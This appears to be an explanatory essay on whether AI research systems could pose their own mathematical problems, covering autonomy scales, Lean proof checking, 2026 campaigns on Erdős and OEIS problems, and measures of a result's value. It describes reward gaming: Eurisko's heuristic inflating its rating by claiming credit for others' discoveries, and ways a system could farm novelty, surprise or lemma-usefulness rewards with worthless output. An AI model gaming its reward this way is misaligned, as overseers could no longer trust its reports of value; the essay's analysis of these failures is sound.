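# Whether AI research systems could set their own problems, and how the answers could be checked

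## What would it mean for an AI system to set its own problems?

An AI research system is a computer program that works on scientific or mathematical questions. It may search the literature, run calculations, propose a proof or control laboratory equipment. People nearly always choose the question. King (2026) observes in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* that present systems usually work in fields chosen by people and rarely decide which scientific problems are important. Some researchers expect that to change. A system that became good enough at answering questions might run out of human ones that challenge it and start to write its own, for example in mathematics or physics.

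Most of these systems run on a large language model, a program trained on a huge amount of text to continue a piece of writing. The text a model receives is called its prompt. In an AI agent, the model chooses an action, such as running some code, the result goes into the next prompt, and the cycle repeats until the job ends. An agent therefore routinely prompts itself, but that doesn't mean it set the problem it is working on. If a programmer tells an agent to fix a bug, the agent may write itself two hundred prompts, all to carry out the programmer's request.

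Reinforcement learning trains a model using a numerical reward. Harris (2025), in *Are we heading for a future of superintelligent AI mathematicians?*, reports the computer scientist Sanjeev Arora's description of the standard version. The model produces many solutions to a large bank of questions, and training then refines the model using the solutions that people labelled most correct. People supply both the questions and the labels. Arora thinks programs that check proofs will soon take over the labelling, which would leave people supplying only the questions.

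### One turn of a research loop

A system that set its own problems would need three roles. A proposer writes the problem, a solver attempts it, and a checker decides whether the attempt is right. One model can be both proposer and solver. The checker might be a person, an experiment, another model or an ordinary program. A research loop runs these roles in turn and uses each result to choose the next problem.

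Suppose a post office sells only 3-cent and 5-cent stamps. The proposer sets the problem of finding the largest amount that these stamps cannot make exactly. The solver tries small amounts, finds that 1, 2, 4 and 7 cannot be made, and answers 7. The checker first confirms that 7 cannot be made, because using no 5-cent stamp leaves 7 to make up and using one leaves 2, and neither is a multiple of 3. It then confirms that every larger amount can be made, because 8, 9 and 10 can be made and adding 3-cent stamps to those reaches all the rest. The answer passes the check and is rewarded.

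Now the proposer changes the stamp values. With 5 and 8 cents the answer is 27, and with 3 and 7 it is 11. In both cases, the answer is the product of the two values minus their sum (5 × 8 − 5 − 8 = 27). The next question could be whether this pattern always holds, which is a much better question than the one the loop started from.

But the proposer could also have picked 4-cent and 6-cent stamps. Those make only even amounts, so there is no largest amount that they cannot make, and the question has no answer. Or, after the general rule had been proved, it could have kept asking about 11 and 13 cents, then 11 and 14, and collected correct answers that add nothing. A self-posed problem therefore needs one check of the answer and another of whether the question means what it appears to mean and is worth asking.

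### Five degrees of independence

"Setting its own problems" can describe quite different arrangements.

| Degree | What the system decides | With the stamps |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Solving a given problem | How to answer | A person asks about 3 and 5 cents |
| 2. Inventing sub-problems on the way | Which smaller questions would help | The system first settles every amount up to 20 cents |
| 3. Picking from a human list | Which listed problem to try | A teacher hands over ten stamp puzzles and the system starts with the sixth |
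| 4. Posing new problems in a given field | What the problem is | A person says "study stamps" and the system asks about three stamp values at once |
| 5. Choosing the field | What to study at all | The system turns to stamps, knots or heat without instruction |

AI systems now routinely solve problems, break goals into subtasks and pick problems from a list. For example, Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics*, point to AI work on the open problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős, a list that came from humans. It is still unclear whether a system could pose new problems in a field, or choose the field.

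Published scales of autonomy roughly agree that a system sets its own problems only at the highest level, if at all. On King's scale, which runs from 0 to 5, a level 3 system runs experiments within a question that people fixed beforehand, a level 4 system formulates subsidiary questions within a broad domain that people define, and only a level 5 system identifies important problems itself. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on building an open model for mathematics and search, separates its top two levels by whether the AI forms its own objectives, and presents the higher one as a reference point that nobody has demonstrated. Even the highest level in *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), a practical guide, starts with a researcher's idea or question.

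These levels don't measure the quality of a system's work. King points out that a level 5 system may produce trivial or incorrect work while a level 3 system makes an important discovery.

### Proofs, Lean and certificates

A conjecture is a statement proposed as probably true without a proof. The stamp rule was a conjecture after three examples, and three million more would not have proved it, since there are infinitely many pairs of stamp values and a single failure would disprove it. The Riemann hypothesis, about the prime numbers, was a conjecture from 1859 until it was proved with AI in November 2026. A proof is a chain of reasoning from accepted assumptions that leaves no case out. The remark about 8, 9 and 10 cents is a proof that covers infinitely many amounts in one line.

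Ordinary proofs skip steps that a trained reader can fill in. A formal proof skips nothing, and its language is so exact that a program can check every step. Lean is a programming language and proof assistant for writing and checking such proofs. The claim that 3-cent and 5-cent stamps cannot make 7 cents looks like this in Lean:

`¬ ∃ x y : ℕ, 3 * x + 5 * y = 7`

In words, no counting numbers x and y (zero included) satisfy 3x + 5y = 7. Replacing ℕ with ℤ, which includes negative numbers, makes the claim false, because x = −1 and y = 2 is a solution. Mathematicians need to know whether a formal statement means what people take it to mean, a property called statement fidelity, and checking the proof does not establish this.

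Lean's kernel, a small core program, accepts or rejects each step of a proof. As long as the kernel is sound, it will reject a false step even if everything around it, including the AI system that wrote the proof, contains mistakes.

Mathlib is Lean's shared library of definitions and theorems, reviewed by its community, so people don't have to start from the axioms each time. Barkeshli and colleagues report that the longest proof in Mathlib in October 2025 ran to about 600 lines, and that the same proof would grow to about 10^104 in basic Lean terms alone, with every shared part written out wherever it occurs. Asterisk's *Automating Math* describes proof assistants as mostly a last step, for checking work once the creative part is over. They can now check more than before. *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics* (Baker, September 2026) noted the news that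 Fermat's Last Theorem had been formalised in Lean.

This matters because checking an answer is often far easier than finding one. A sudoku can take an hour to fill in and a minute to check. To factor 8,051 by hand, you might try dividing it by each prime in turn until you reached the twenty-third, 83. To check the answer, you only have to multiply 83 by 97. The gap grows quickly with the size of the number. For a 200-digit number, the same method could mean trying divisors up to 100 digits long, while the multiplication would still be trivial for a computer. Something like this pair of factors, which is hard to find but easy to check, is called a certificate.

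According to the University of Oxford's *Mathematics and AI*, an AI solution refuted the Jacobian conjecture in July 2026. The conjecture, a claim about when one set of polynomial formulas can undo another, had stood since 1884. The counterexample is a few lines long, and anyone can check it. The same page criticizes the solution for adding no understanding, so an answer that is easy to check does not guarantee much insight.

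Not every answer comes with a certificate. One combination of stamps is enough to show that they can make a given amount, but showing that they can't means ruling out every combination. It is still unknown whether every answer that is quick to check is also quick to find, which is the P versus NP problem.

### The argument

With these terms in place, the case for expecting self-posed problems runs as follows.

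1. The system earns reward for the knowledge it produces.
2. Human questions stop being challenging for it.
3. Harder questions then bring more reward.
4. The system can formulate such questions.
5. It can tell when it has answered them.

So the system will set its own problems, and people may be unable to follow the answers.

Premise 1 needs someone to build a reward that tracks knowledge, rather than a score for correct answers to supplied questions. The reward would have to depend on whether a result is new, or the loop could keep earning it forever from problems about 11- and 13-cent stamps. Barkeshli and colleagues suggest counting a theorem as new if it does not follow easily from the system's existing knowledge.

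Premise 2 requires more than outgrowing an exam. In 2024 a combined Google system solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, and spent three days on three of them. A year later, according to the Heidelberg Laureate Forum's *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks*, the contest no longer challenged the most advanced models. For the premise to hold, systems would also have to outgrow the open problems that people have written down, or at least those from which a system could still learn something. The premise could also hold if a system answered questions faster than people could write them.

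Premise 3 is partly arithmetic. If an attempt at a question uses c units of computing and has probability p of earning a reward v, the average reward per unit of computing is pv/c. An easy question with p = 0.9, c = 1 and v = 1 yields 0.9. A hard one with p = 0.01 and c = 10 yields v/1000, so its reward must be more than 900 times as large for it to be the better choice. Harder questions therefore bring more reward per unit of computing only if v rises faster with difficulty than c/p does, or if easy questions stop earning rewards.

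Generating billions of true statements is easy, but premise 4 also requires selecting among them. In what Barkeshli and colleagues call the silliest example, a system joins k true statements in pairs with "and", then repeats the process on the results. After j rounds there are about k^(2^j) statements, so ten become a hundred million in three rounds, none of them interesting to read. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) requires generated tasks to be solvable, diverse and matched to the model's current ability. A research question must also be worth answering. *Questioning the Questions* (2026) identifies two kinds of failure, invalid questions and repeated ones, and both have already occurred in the stamp loop.

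Premise 5 requires a checker that works when no person knows the answer. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) argues that to reach superhuman performance, models will have to train on problems whose solutions people cannot supply, and so must judge their own output. In mathematics, a proof assistant's kernel could do part of that judging, but a person or machine has to run an experiment to check a claim about nature.

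The last clause of the conclusion, that people may be unable to follow, requires an assumption about people beyond the five premises. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, provide a way to state it exactly. Let ℓ(t, T) be an observer's error in predicting a system's T-th output after seeing the first t. The outputs are novel if, for any fixed t, there is always a later output with a larger expected error. They are learnable if seeing more of the history lowers the error, so that ℓ(t′, T) is smaller on average than ℓ(t, T) whenever t < t′ < T. Both properties depend on the observer. A mouse might find a series of aircraft designs novel but learn nothing from them, while an engineering student would learn a good deal. People lose track of a system, in this sense, when its results stay novel to them but stop being learnable.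 *Math after AI* (2026) conjectures that this will not happen, because new abstractions have always let people compress what they know, though it acknowledges that we may not follow every step of a proof.

### Early statements

Programs that generate their own concepts and conjectures have existed for decades. King lists two by Douglas Lenat, AM (1977) and EURISKO (1983). The worry about scientists being left behind appears in Chiang's short story *Catching crumbs from the table* (2000), where ordinary scientists are reduced to interpreting the science of enhanced humans rather than machines.

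*POWERPLAY* (Schmidhuber, 2011) describes a program that sets its own problems by searching for a new task together with a modified version of its own solver. It accepts the pair only if it can demonstrate that the old solver fails at the task, that the new one succeeds, and that the new one can still do everything learned before. A solved task no longer qualifies, so the program has to keep inventing new ones. It doesn't need a greater reward for harder questions. The search takes whichever new task is quickest to find and validate, and Schmidhuber expected the easy ones to run out soon on general-purpose architectures. Premise 3 is therefore stronger than necessary, since it would be enough to give no reward for old questions. Schmidhuber also advised against releasing a general version on the internet, because it would keep changing in ways that are hard to predict.

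Versions of this idea about modern AI are recent. In May 2024 Complex Events' *A Future Artificial Intelligence May Attain Concepts Unknown To Mankind* asserted that an AI exploring the universe might form concepts it could never explain to us. A year later *Absolute Zero* described self-play training in which one model proposes tasks, solves them and learns from both. In September 2025 Harris reported that Arora saw mathematics heading towards AI that writes the questions as well as the proofs. On a panel at the same meeting, the mathematical physicist Yang-Hui He said he would accept a proof of the Riemann hypothesis even if it meant mathematicians would "become priests to oracles".

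Barkeshli and colleagues (April 2026) come closest to the step from premise 2 to the conclusion. They describe AI settling problems that people posed as "something we now have learned to expect!" and ask whether it can go further and find important new structures unaided.

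## Have human problems stopped being challenging for AI?

School and contest problems no longer challenge the best AI models, but research problems still do. In 2026 AI systems solved hundreds of open math problems, including some very famous ones. But in every campaign where the number of open problems attempted was disclosed, the system failed on most of them.

Human problems could run out in several ways. A benchmark, a fixed set of problems for comparing models, runs out when good models all score about the same on it. A training task runs out when a model stops learning from it. Open problems run out when a system solves nearly every one it tries. Premise 2 holds only if training tasks or open problems run out.

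### The campaigns of 2026

Aletheia, an agent from Google DeepMind, writes its proofs in ordinary mathematical language. One part generates a solution, another checks it and a third revises it, and the cycle repeats until the solution passes the check or the agent reaches a limit. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, February 2026) describes running Aletheia on 700 problems from a public database of open Erdős problems maintained by the mathematician Thomas Bloom. A problem listed as open in a database may be one that hardly anybody has tried. Aletheia solved four open questions autonomously (0.6%). Feng and colleagues rated the novelty of three of these solutions as negligible and that of the fourth as minor. They left out another solution after discovering that the problem, which dates from 1980, was nearly identical to one in a 2012 exam for Chinese school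 pupils.

In May Google DeepMind reported a campaign that used Lean to check proofs from its AlphaProof Nexus system. The system keeps a population of unfinished proofs. Some models edit the drafts and try to fill their gaps, while others rank them for plausibility, clarity and novelty. The system works mostly on the high-ranked drafts until one has no gaps left and passes the checker. It proved or disproved 44 of 492 conjectures (9%) from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), a catalogue of number sequences whose contributors also record patterns they suspect but cannot prove (Adamczewski, 2026, *OEIS Open*).

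The same team also ran a proof-search agent on 353 Lean statements about Erdős problems, and it resolved nine, or 2.5%. The nine statements belong to seven problems, of which Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, count only four as unambiguously solved. Problem 138 is one of the other three. It concerns W(k), the smallest N for which every colouring of the numbers from 1 to N in red or blue gives k equally spaced numbers of the same colour. For example, W(3) = 9. Erdős asked whether W(k) eventually outgrows every exponential, or whether W(k)^(1/k) → ∞. The May campaign settled a variant of this question. In October *h1* (2026), a paper on an automated prover, also listed a variant among eight new proofs. Adamczewski and Bloom still list the main question as open.

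In August Adamczewski repeated the OEIS test with general-purpose models and a much simpler agent, which had a command line, a text editor and a meter for its remaining budget. With up to $50 per conjecture, Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 147 of the same 492 conjectures, or 30%. On a random subset of 100 with a $200 limit, Claude Fable 5 resolved 44. This is the best evidence of a trend, because the conjectures stayed the same and the cost per solution was similar. But nobody checked all 492 Lean statements against the original conjectures, and a wrongly translated conjecture is likely to be easier to settle than the real one.

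On 1 August OpenAI published ten results from an internal version of Astra, then its next major model. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (OpenAI, 2026) describes them as "a selection", each solving or making substantial progress on a long-standing problem. Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had not said how many problems it had tried without success, so nobody can calculate a success rate. The cost is also unclear. Willison took it to be under $2,000 per problem, but thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes a statement that seems to mean roughly $2,000 for all ten.

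The mathematician Terence Tao had complained about such gaps in a lecture that year: "Successes are announced and failures are not." Adamczewski and Bloom responded with a fixed list of 68 conjectures, which Bloom picked from his database as some of the hardest and most interesting still open. Any solution had to be good enough for a paper in a high-level journal if a person had found it. Five models each got one attempt per conjecture, with $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two, or 3%, and the other four models resolved none.

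Further attempts with larger budgets, which cost more than $220,000 in total, brought Astra's count to five. One of these was Erdős's problem 1, which dates from 1931. It concerns sets of n whole numbers in which every subset has a different sum, such as the powers of two from 1 to 2^(n−1). Erdős asked whether the largest number in such a set must be at least some fixed fraction of 2^n. Astra proved that the largest number can be an arbitrarily small fraction of 2^n.

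OpenAI's largest release followed on 6 October. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports 722 papers in 372 groups, from about 4,000 problems that OpenAI had given to an internal model. The number of groups is about 9% of the number of problems. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026) adds that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent.

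The count was still 372 on 10 October, when *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) broke it down. OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. The full solutions would number about 234, or 6% of the 4,000. Mathematicians had not yet checked many of them.

### Why the rates are not one trend

| 2026 | System | Source of the problems | Solved | Rate | What counted |
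|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | Aletheia | Bloom's database | 4 of 700 | 0.6% | A written proof that AI graders and experts accepted |
| May | Google DeepMind's proof search | Erdős statements that contributors had put into Lean | 9 of 353 | 2.5% | A Lean proof or disproof, including parts and variants |
| May | AlphaProof Nexus | OEIS conjectures that a model selected | 44 of 492 | 9% | A Lean proof or disproof |
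| August | Claude Opus 4.8 | The same OEIS conjectures | 147 of 492 | 30% | A Lean proof or disproof for up to $50 |
| August | Astra, internal version | Long-standing problems | 10 of an unknown number | Unknown | A solution or substantial progress |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, pre-release | Bloom's choice of hard problems | 2 of 68 | 3% | A Lean proof or disproof for up to $300 |
| October | OpenAI internal model | Open problems that OpenAI posed | 372 of about 4,000 | 9% | A solution, a special case or other progress |

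The choice of problems can affect the success rate more than the choice of model. Claude Fable 5 resolved 44% of its OEIS conjectures and none of Bloom's 68, even though it had a larger budget for Bloom's. The fifteenfold increase between the first and last rows therefore doesn't mean that AI became fifteen times better at open problems in eight months. Similarly, Leech and colleagues mention a 45% success rate from an earlier OpenAI announcement, five times the rate in October, but the drop doesn't mean that OpenAI's models got worse.

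The lists also differ in how much attention people had paid to them. Nearly half of the OEIS conjectures concern sequences whose entries cite no literature. Bloom had earlier criticised using his whole database to measure AI progress, because many of the problems that AI solved were obscure and needed only small changes to known methods. He makes an exception for a few problems, including the unit distance conjecture of 1946, about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. An OpenAI model found a counterexample in May, and Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* says that the result shook the mathematical world.

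The costs give a better idea of the range of difficulty. A successful OEIS attempt by Claude Opus 4.8 cost about $10 on average. If all 345 failed attempts used their full $50, the whole run cost about $18,700, or $127 per solution. Astra's main run on Bloom's list cost roughly $20,000 and produced two solutions, or about $10,000 per solution. By premise 3, a system working for reward would not attempt Bloom's problems unless the reward for each was about 80 times that for an OEIS conjecture. With rewards that high, the system would have plenty of harder questions to move on to without writing any itself.

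### Who supplied the problems

People posed nearly all of these problems. A model came closest to posing its own in the OEIS campaign, where Google DeepMind's researchers gave Gemini 2,649 conjectures and asked it to select 500 that were non-trivial, interesting, not famous and suitable for automated proof. Picking from a human list is degree 3 on the scale of independence. Eight of the 500 later dropped out for technical reasons, and one prolific mathematician, Zhi-Wei Sun, had proposed 37% of those that remained. OpenAI did not explain in its October announcement how it picked its 4,000.

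Other lists are larger. OpenConjecture collects conjectures from research papers, so its questions still come from people, even if a program collected them. Left to Solve's *57,410 open math problems, attacked by AI agents* combines several collections, and 1,939 of its problems already have Lean statements that anyone can give to an agent.

*h1* contains an exception. Two of its eight proofs concern conjectures about graphs (networks of points and lines) from *Written on the Wall II*, a list that the computer program Graffiti.pc generated. Both conjectures were proved only after their statements were corrected.

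### What is still open

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for each of seven problems. Four were still open on 29 November 2026, according to *7道百萬數學題 AI宣稱攻下2道半* (陳, 2026).

- **P versus NP.** Nobody claims a solution. In October OpenAI put forward a refutation of the exponential time hypothesis, a stronger assumption about how slow some searches must be, but this would not settle P versus NP.
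- **The mass gap.** In the theory of the force that binds quarks inside protons, does the lightest possible particle have a mass above zero? OpenAI announced a Lean proof in October that the theory exists mathematically, which is the other half of the same prize problem.
- **The Hodge conjecture.** For certain spaces defined by polynomial equations, it says which of their geometric features come from smaller spaces of the same kind. OpenAI has published partial results.
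- **The Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture.** It relates the solutions of an elliptic curve in fractions to a function built from counts of its solutions in remainder arithmetic. Here too OpenAI has published partial results.

The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (4 December 2026) discusses only the Riemann hypothesis and the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow, which OpenAI said in September it had solved.

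AI has also made rapid progress on a question about elliptic curves without getting close to an answer. An elliptic curve is an equation such as y² = x³ − 2. Starting from the solution x = 3, y = 5, a geometric rule produces infinitely many other solutions in fractions. The rank of a curve is the number of independent solutions needed to produce all the rest, apart from a finite number. In September, Bischoff (2026) reported in *AI steals mathematicians’ record for most complicated curve* that Claude had taken only days to beat the record for the highest known rank. By 17 October, as theHigherGeometer (2026) noted, Noam Elkies, Zev Klagsbrun and Samuel Li had taken the record back with a curve of rank at least 32. Its rank is exactly 32 if two unproved conjectures hold, one of them Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer.

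The record is easy to check because *Rank ≥ 32* (2026) lists the 32 solutions, and a computer can confirm that they satisfy the equation and are independent. But mathematicians also want to know whether ranks have an upper limit, which no number of record curves can settle. Quanta Magazine reported in November 2026 that this question was still open.

### What has run out

AI benchmarks built from human problems have repeatedly stopped being challenging. High-school mathematics was still a challenge for AI in mid-2024, according to *FrontierMath* by the research organisation Epoch AI, and by the end of 2025 systems were solving problems meant for top experts. Epoch AI had written hundreds of these expert-level problems for its FrontierMath benchmark. Its *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* found that by October 2025 models had solved 165 of 290 problems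 at least once. In 2026 the First Proof project collected ten research problems whose solutions the contributors had never published. Four AI systems tried them, and expert referees gave at least one passing grade on seven of the ten.

Epoch AI then built a benchmark, *Open Problems*, out of problems that nobody had solved. At the end of July it contained 50, each with a program that can check a proposed solution. One problem was to construct a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a 668-by-668 grid of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Nobody had known how to construct one, but a program can check a proposed matrix by comparing just 222,778 pairs of rows. On 12 August Epoch AI provisionally marked the problem as solved by AI, after an Anthropic researcher credited three people and Claude with the solution.

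The benchmark also sorts problems by importance. In Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026), a "solid result" would please a strong researcher in the area but probably attract little attention outside its subfield, while a "breakthrough" would interest the typical mathematician in any field. This matters for premise 2 because a system could solve problems in the lower tiers and still struggle with the top one. Epoch AI judged in July 2026 that even the most impressive AI results had applied known techniques, and it wants to see whether AI can develop new theory to solve a problem. The format is limited because most open problems ask for a general proof, which a simple checking program can't assess. Epoch AI has also had to withdraw several problems because their checkers were unreliable or their solutions would not have been notable enough.

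It is harder to say whether training tasks have run out, since all these campaigns tested models after training. Adamczewski and Bloom's repeated attempts provide some evidence, because a model learns nothing from a task that it always or never solves. Of the 68 conjectures, Astra solved two on every attempt, three on some attempts, and the other 63 never. Budgets varied, and a single success might be luck. Still, most of the conjectures were too hard to be useful for training, which is the opposite of what premise 2 implies.

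Open problems remain, but some that seemed out of reach in September did not stay that way for long. One of the 63 problems Astra failed to solve in Adamczewski and Bloom's test concerns the smallest number of colours needed to colour the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart share a colour. Mathematicians knew that the number was five, six or seven, and Astra had to prove or disprove that it was five. *OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow, 2026) lists a proof that five colours are not enough among the October results, within weeks of the test. The proof would leave six and seven as the only candidates.

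ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) ranks problems by importance, using comparisons made by language models. Leech and colleagues count 90 of the 500 among the apparent proofs in the October release, so more than four in five have no apparent proof there. On 2 December, djbinder (2026) called frontier systems superhuman at finding solutions to open problems in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*. AI systems can be superhuman in this sense even if most open problems remain hard for them, because the comparison is with mathematicians, who haven't solved those problems either.

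The stock of good open problems could also shrink if AI solves them faster than people pose new ones. Tao (2026) described fruitful open problems as being mined "in a non-renewable fashion", and compared the danger to a shortage of drinking water in a country surrounded by ocean. Unfruitful problems are easy to pose. For example, anyone can ask for the 10^10^10th digit of π, but working it out would probably teach us nothing about anything else.

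People can respond by changing what they ask for. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* (2026) describes how students at the California Institute of Technology planned a contest in which teams would use AI to solve open problems. After thousands of people signed a letter of protest, the students changed the task to finding new proofs of old results. One theorem on their list was proved in 1963, but the proof runs to more than 250 pages, so a short one that people could understand would still be worth having.

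## What goal would lead a system to ask hard and worthwhile questions?

A system would ask hard and worthwhile questions if its reward measured the value of an answer and that value rose fast enough with difficulty to justify the extra work. Premise 1 assumes that someone can build such a reward, and premise 3 assumes that value rises that fast. Researchers have been trying to define what makes a result valuable since the 1970s. Their programs rediscovered a fair amount of elementary mathematics and posed some conjectures that mathematicians later proved. But a system can score well on each of the main measures of value with results that nobody would want.

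### A choice of three questions

A question's yield is again pv/c, where p is the chance of success, v is the question's value and c is its cost. Suppose a system can choose between three kinds of question.

| Question | Value | Chance | Cost | Yield if every result counts as 1 | Yield if results count by value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Medium | 8 | 0.5 | 10 | 0.05 | 0.4 |
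| Hard | 4,000 | 0.05 | 100 | 0.0005 | 2 |

A system rewarded for each result asks the easy question, which yields 2,000 times as much reward as the hard one. If the reward depends on value instead, the system asks the hard question. It doesn't choose the medium question in either case, because that question is worth eight times as much as the easy one, but an attempt takes ten times the resources and fails half the time. Premise 3 therefore depends on how value is measured.

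The measure must also score bad questions correctly. Suppose it gives a value of 3 to a worthless result that the system is certain to get with one unit of effort. That question yields 3 per unit of effort, so the system asks it instead of the hard question. The system would do this even if the measure were wrong about only that one question out of a million.

Even with a perfect measure, the choice between easy and hard questions depends heavily on how much weight the system gives to later rewards. Ten attempts at hard questions take 1,000 units of computing, and there is a 60% chance that all ten fail. Barkeshli and colleagues describe the usual objective in reinforcement learning as expected future reward, discounted so that a reward counts for less the later it comes. If there is an endless supply of both kinds of question and rewards lose 2% of their value with each unit of computing,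 asking easy questions forever is worth 49 and asking hard ones forever is worth about 31. If rewards lose only 0.1%, the totals are about 1,000 and 1,900. The person who sets the discount may therefore decide which questions the system asks.

### Measures of value and how they fail

**Number of theorems.** The crudest goal is to prove as many theorems as possible. *What makes a theorem interesting?* (Gangloff, 2026) describes a 1950s baseline called the British Museum algorithm. This algorithm lists everything that follows from the axioms, but almost none of it is what anyone would call mathematics. A system could score just as well by joining true statements with "and".

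A system could aim for novelty. One measure of it comes from HR, a program by Simon Colton. *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues, 2025) defines the score as the share of known concepts that have exactly the same examples as the new one, with a lower share meaning a more novel concept. An arbitrary concept like "even, or equal to 17" does very well on this measure, because probably no other known concept has exactly those examples, and a system could make a similar concept with any other odd number. Novelty also gives no credit for some valuable work, such as Gangloff's example of a reformulation that adds no new fact but shortens many proofs.

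A system could be rewarded for **surprise**. The surprise of a result is −log₂ P, where P is the probability the system gave it in advance, so a result with a probability of 1/8 carries 3 bits. *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (Herrmann and Schmidhuber, 2026) explains the standard failure, called the noisy TV, in which a system rewarded for surprise gets stuck in front of a screen full of static that it can never predict and learns nothing from.

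A common fix is to reward the system for how much its beliefs change instead. The information gain from an observation x is the sum, over all possible explanations h, of P(h|x) log₂ (P(h|x)/P(h)). Screen static soon brings no reward, because seeing more of it doesn't change the system's beliefs. But the system could still collect rewards for unimportant information by bending a coin, tossing it until it knew how biased the coin was, and then repeating this with another coin.

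**Compression progress.** Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, proposed rewarding a system whenever it finds a shorter description of everything it has observed. If L is a length in bits, the description has two parts:

`C = L(model) + L(data, given the model)`

The system's reward is the amount by which its description of the data gets shorter as it learns to compress them better. Schmidhuber equates the beauty of data, for a particular observer, with how short their description is, and their interest with how quickly that description is shrinking. A dark room is beautiful in this sense but soon boring, because nothing is left to compress. White noise is boring because no observer can compress it.

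In the stamp loop, this measure would have stopped the questions about 11- and 13-cent stamps. Suppose the system has stored the answers for 1,000 pairs of stamp values without a common factor, at 14 bits each, or 14,000 bits in total. Once it finds the rule that the answer is the product minus the sum, it can replace the table with perhaps 100 bits and earn a reward of 13,900. The next thousand answers earn nothing because the rule already predicts them.

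However, a system that sets its own problems also produces much of its own data. A proposer could fill a table with the remainders when 3a² + 7b is divided by 101 and have a solver find the formula. The solver would earn the reward by compressing the table, and then the proposer could choose another formula. The regularities would be real and new to the solver, but there are infinitely many of them and hardly any are worth knowing.

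Compression progress also comes too late to guide the choice of a question, because the system has to do the work before it can measure the progress. Herrmann and Schmidhuber therefore ask whether past progress predicts future progress. They study how the length of the shortest program that can produce some data within r steps drops as r grows. They prove that the expected further progress falls exponentially with the time since the last drop, and experiments with three simple kinds of computer were consistent with this. A research loop could use this result to decide when to abandon a question. But the result concerns averages, and Gangloff points out that mathematicians value a solution more the longer the problem has stayed open. A system that followed the rule strictly might abandon some of the most valuable problems.

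Schmidhuber's POWERPLAY gets by without a measure of value, so memorising one more random number would qualify as a new task.

A system could score a question by dividing the length of its proof by the length of its statement, which rewards short questions with long answers. Fermat's Last Theorem scores high, but so do routine calculations, and Euclid's theorem that there are infinitely many primes scores low because its proof takes only a few lines.

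*Compression is all you need* (2026) gives a more extreme example, the statement that a formal system has no proof of 0 = 1 with fewer than k symbols. This statement can be short even when k is enormous, because some enormous numbers have short descriptions. But if the formal system is consistent and sufficiently rich, its proof of the statement must be at least a constant times √k symbols long, whatever definitions it uses. For k = 10^12, that is on the order of a million symbols. An AI system could keep raising k and get a harder question each time without learning anything new.

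**Usefulness in later proofs.** Barkeshli and colleagues cite a formula for the value of a new abstraction, such as a definition or a lemma:

`U = cost of the old library − cost of the abstraction − cost of the rewritten library`

In a library of 2,000 lines, 40 proofs might contain the same 12-line argument. Turning it into a lemma would take 13 lines, including the statement, and each proof could then cite it in one line. The rest of the library would shrink to 1,560 lines, so U would be 2,000 − 13 − 1,560 = 427. If only one proof contained the argument, U would be −2.

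Rewarding a system for lemmas that are useful across a library of proofs is harder to cheat than rewarding it for the number of theorems it proves, as long as someone else wrote the library. If the system writes the library, it can produce thousands of pointless proofs that all repeat the same argument, then earn a large reward for stating that argument as a lemma.

### Four early programs

Several of these measures were first tried in programs written long before language models. Douglas Lenat's AM began with elementary set theory and 243 heuristics, or rules of thumb. It represented concepts as short Lisp programs and rated them, for instance by how many examples they had and whether they were linked to other highly rated concepts. It then worked on the top-rated task. AM arrived at the prime numbers, and Lenat also credited it with rediscovering Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number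 above 2 is the sum of two primes.

Critics thought Lenat had read too much into the output. Some of the published rules depended on phrases he had never defined, such as "structurally similar". Another rule gave priority to any concept the user had recently mentioned, so the program's apparent good taste could have come from the user.

In 1984 Lenat and John Seely Brown reexamined why AM had appeared to work. They conceded that any program that generates enough short pieces of Lisp will produce some that an observer can interpret as mathematical concepts. Lisp suited elementary mathematics so well that a small change to a short definition often produced another meaningful one. As the definitions grew longer, small changes produced meaningful ones less often, and AM ran out of discoveries. Its success was therefore weak evidence that its ratings had captured what makes a concept interesting.

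Lenat's next program, Eurisko, from the early 1980s, could also create, change and rate its own heuristics. One of them soon reached almost the highest possible rating. Lenat found that when other heuristics made a valuable discovery, this one added its own name to the list of discoverers. It was overrated, like the question in the toy model.

Graffiti, which Siemion Fajtlowicz wrote at the University of Houston in the mid-1980s, produced far more that mathematicians used. It had a database of graphs and a list of numbers that describe a graph, such as the average distance between two points. It looked for inequalities between these numbers that held for every graph in the database. Its conjectures led to about 80 publications, and Erdős was among the mathematicians who worked on them. Fan Chung proved one of the conjectures, about average distance, in 1988.

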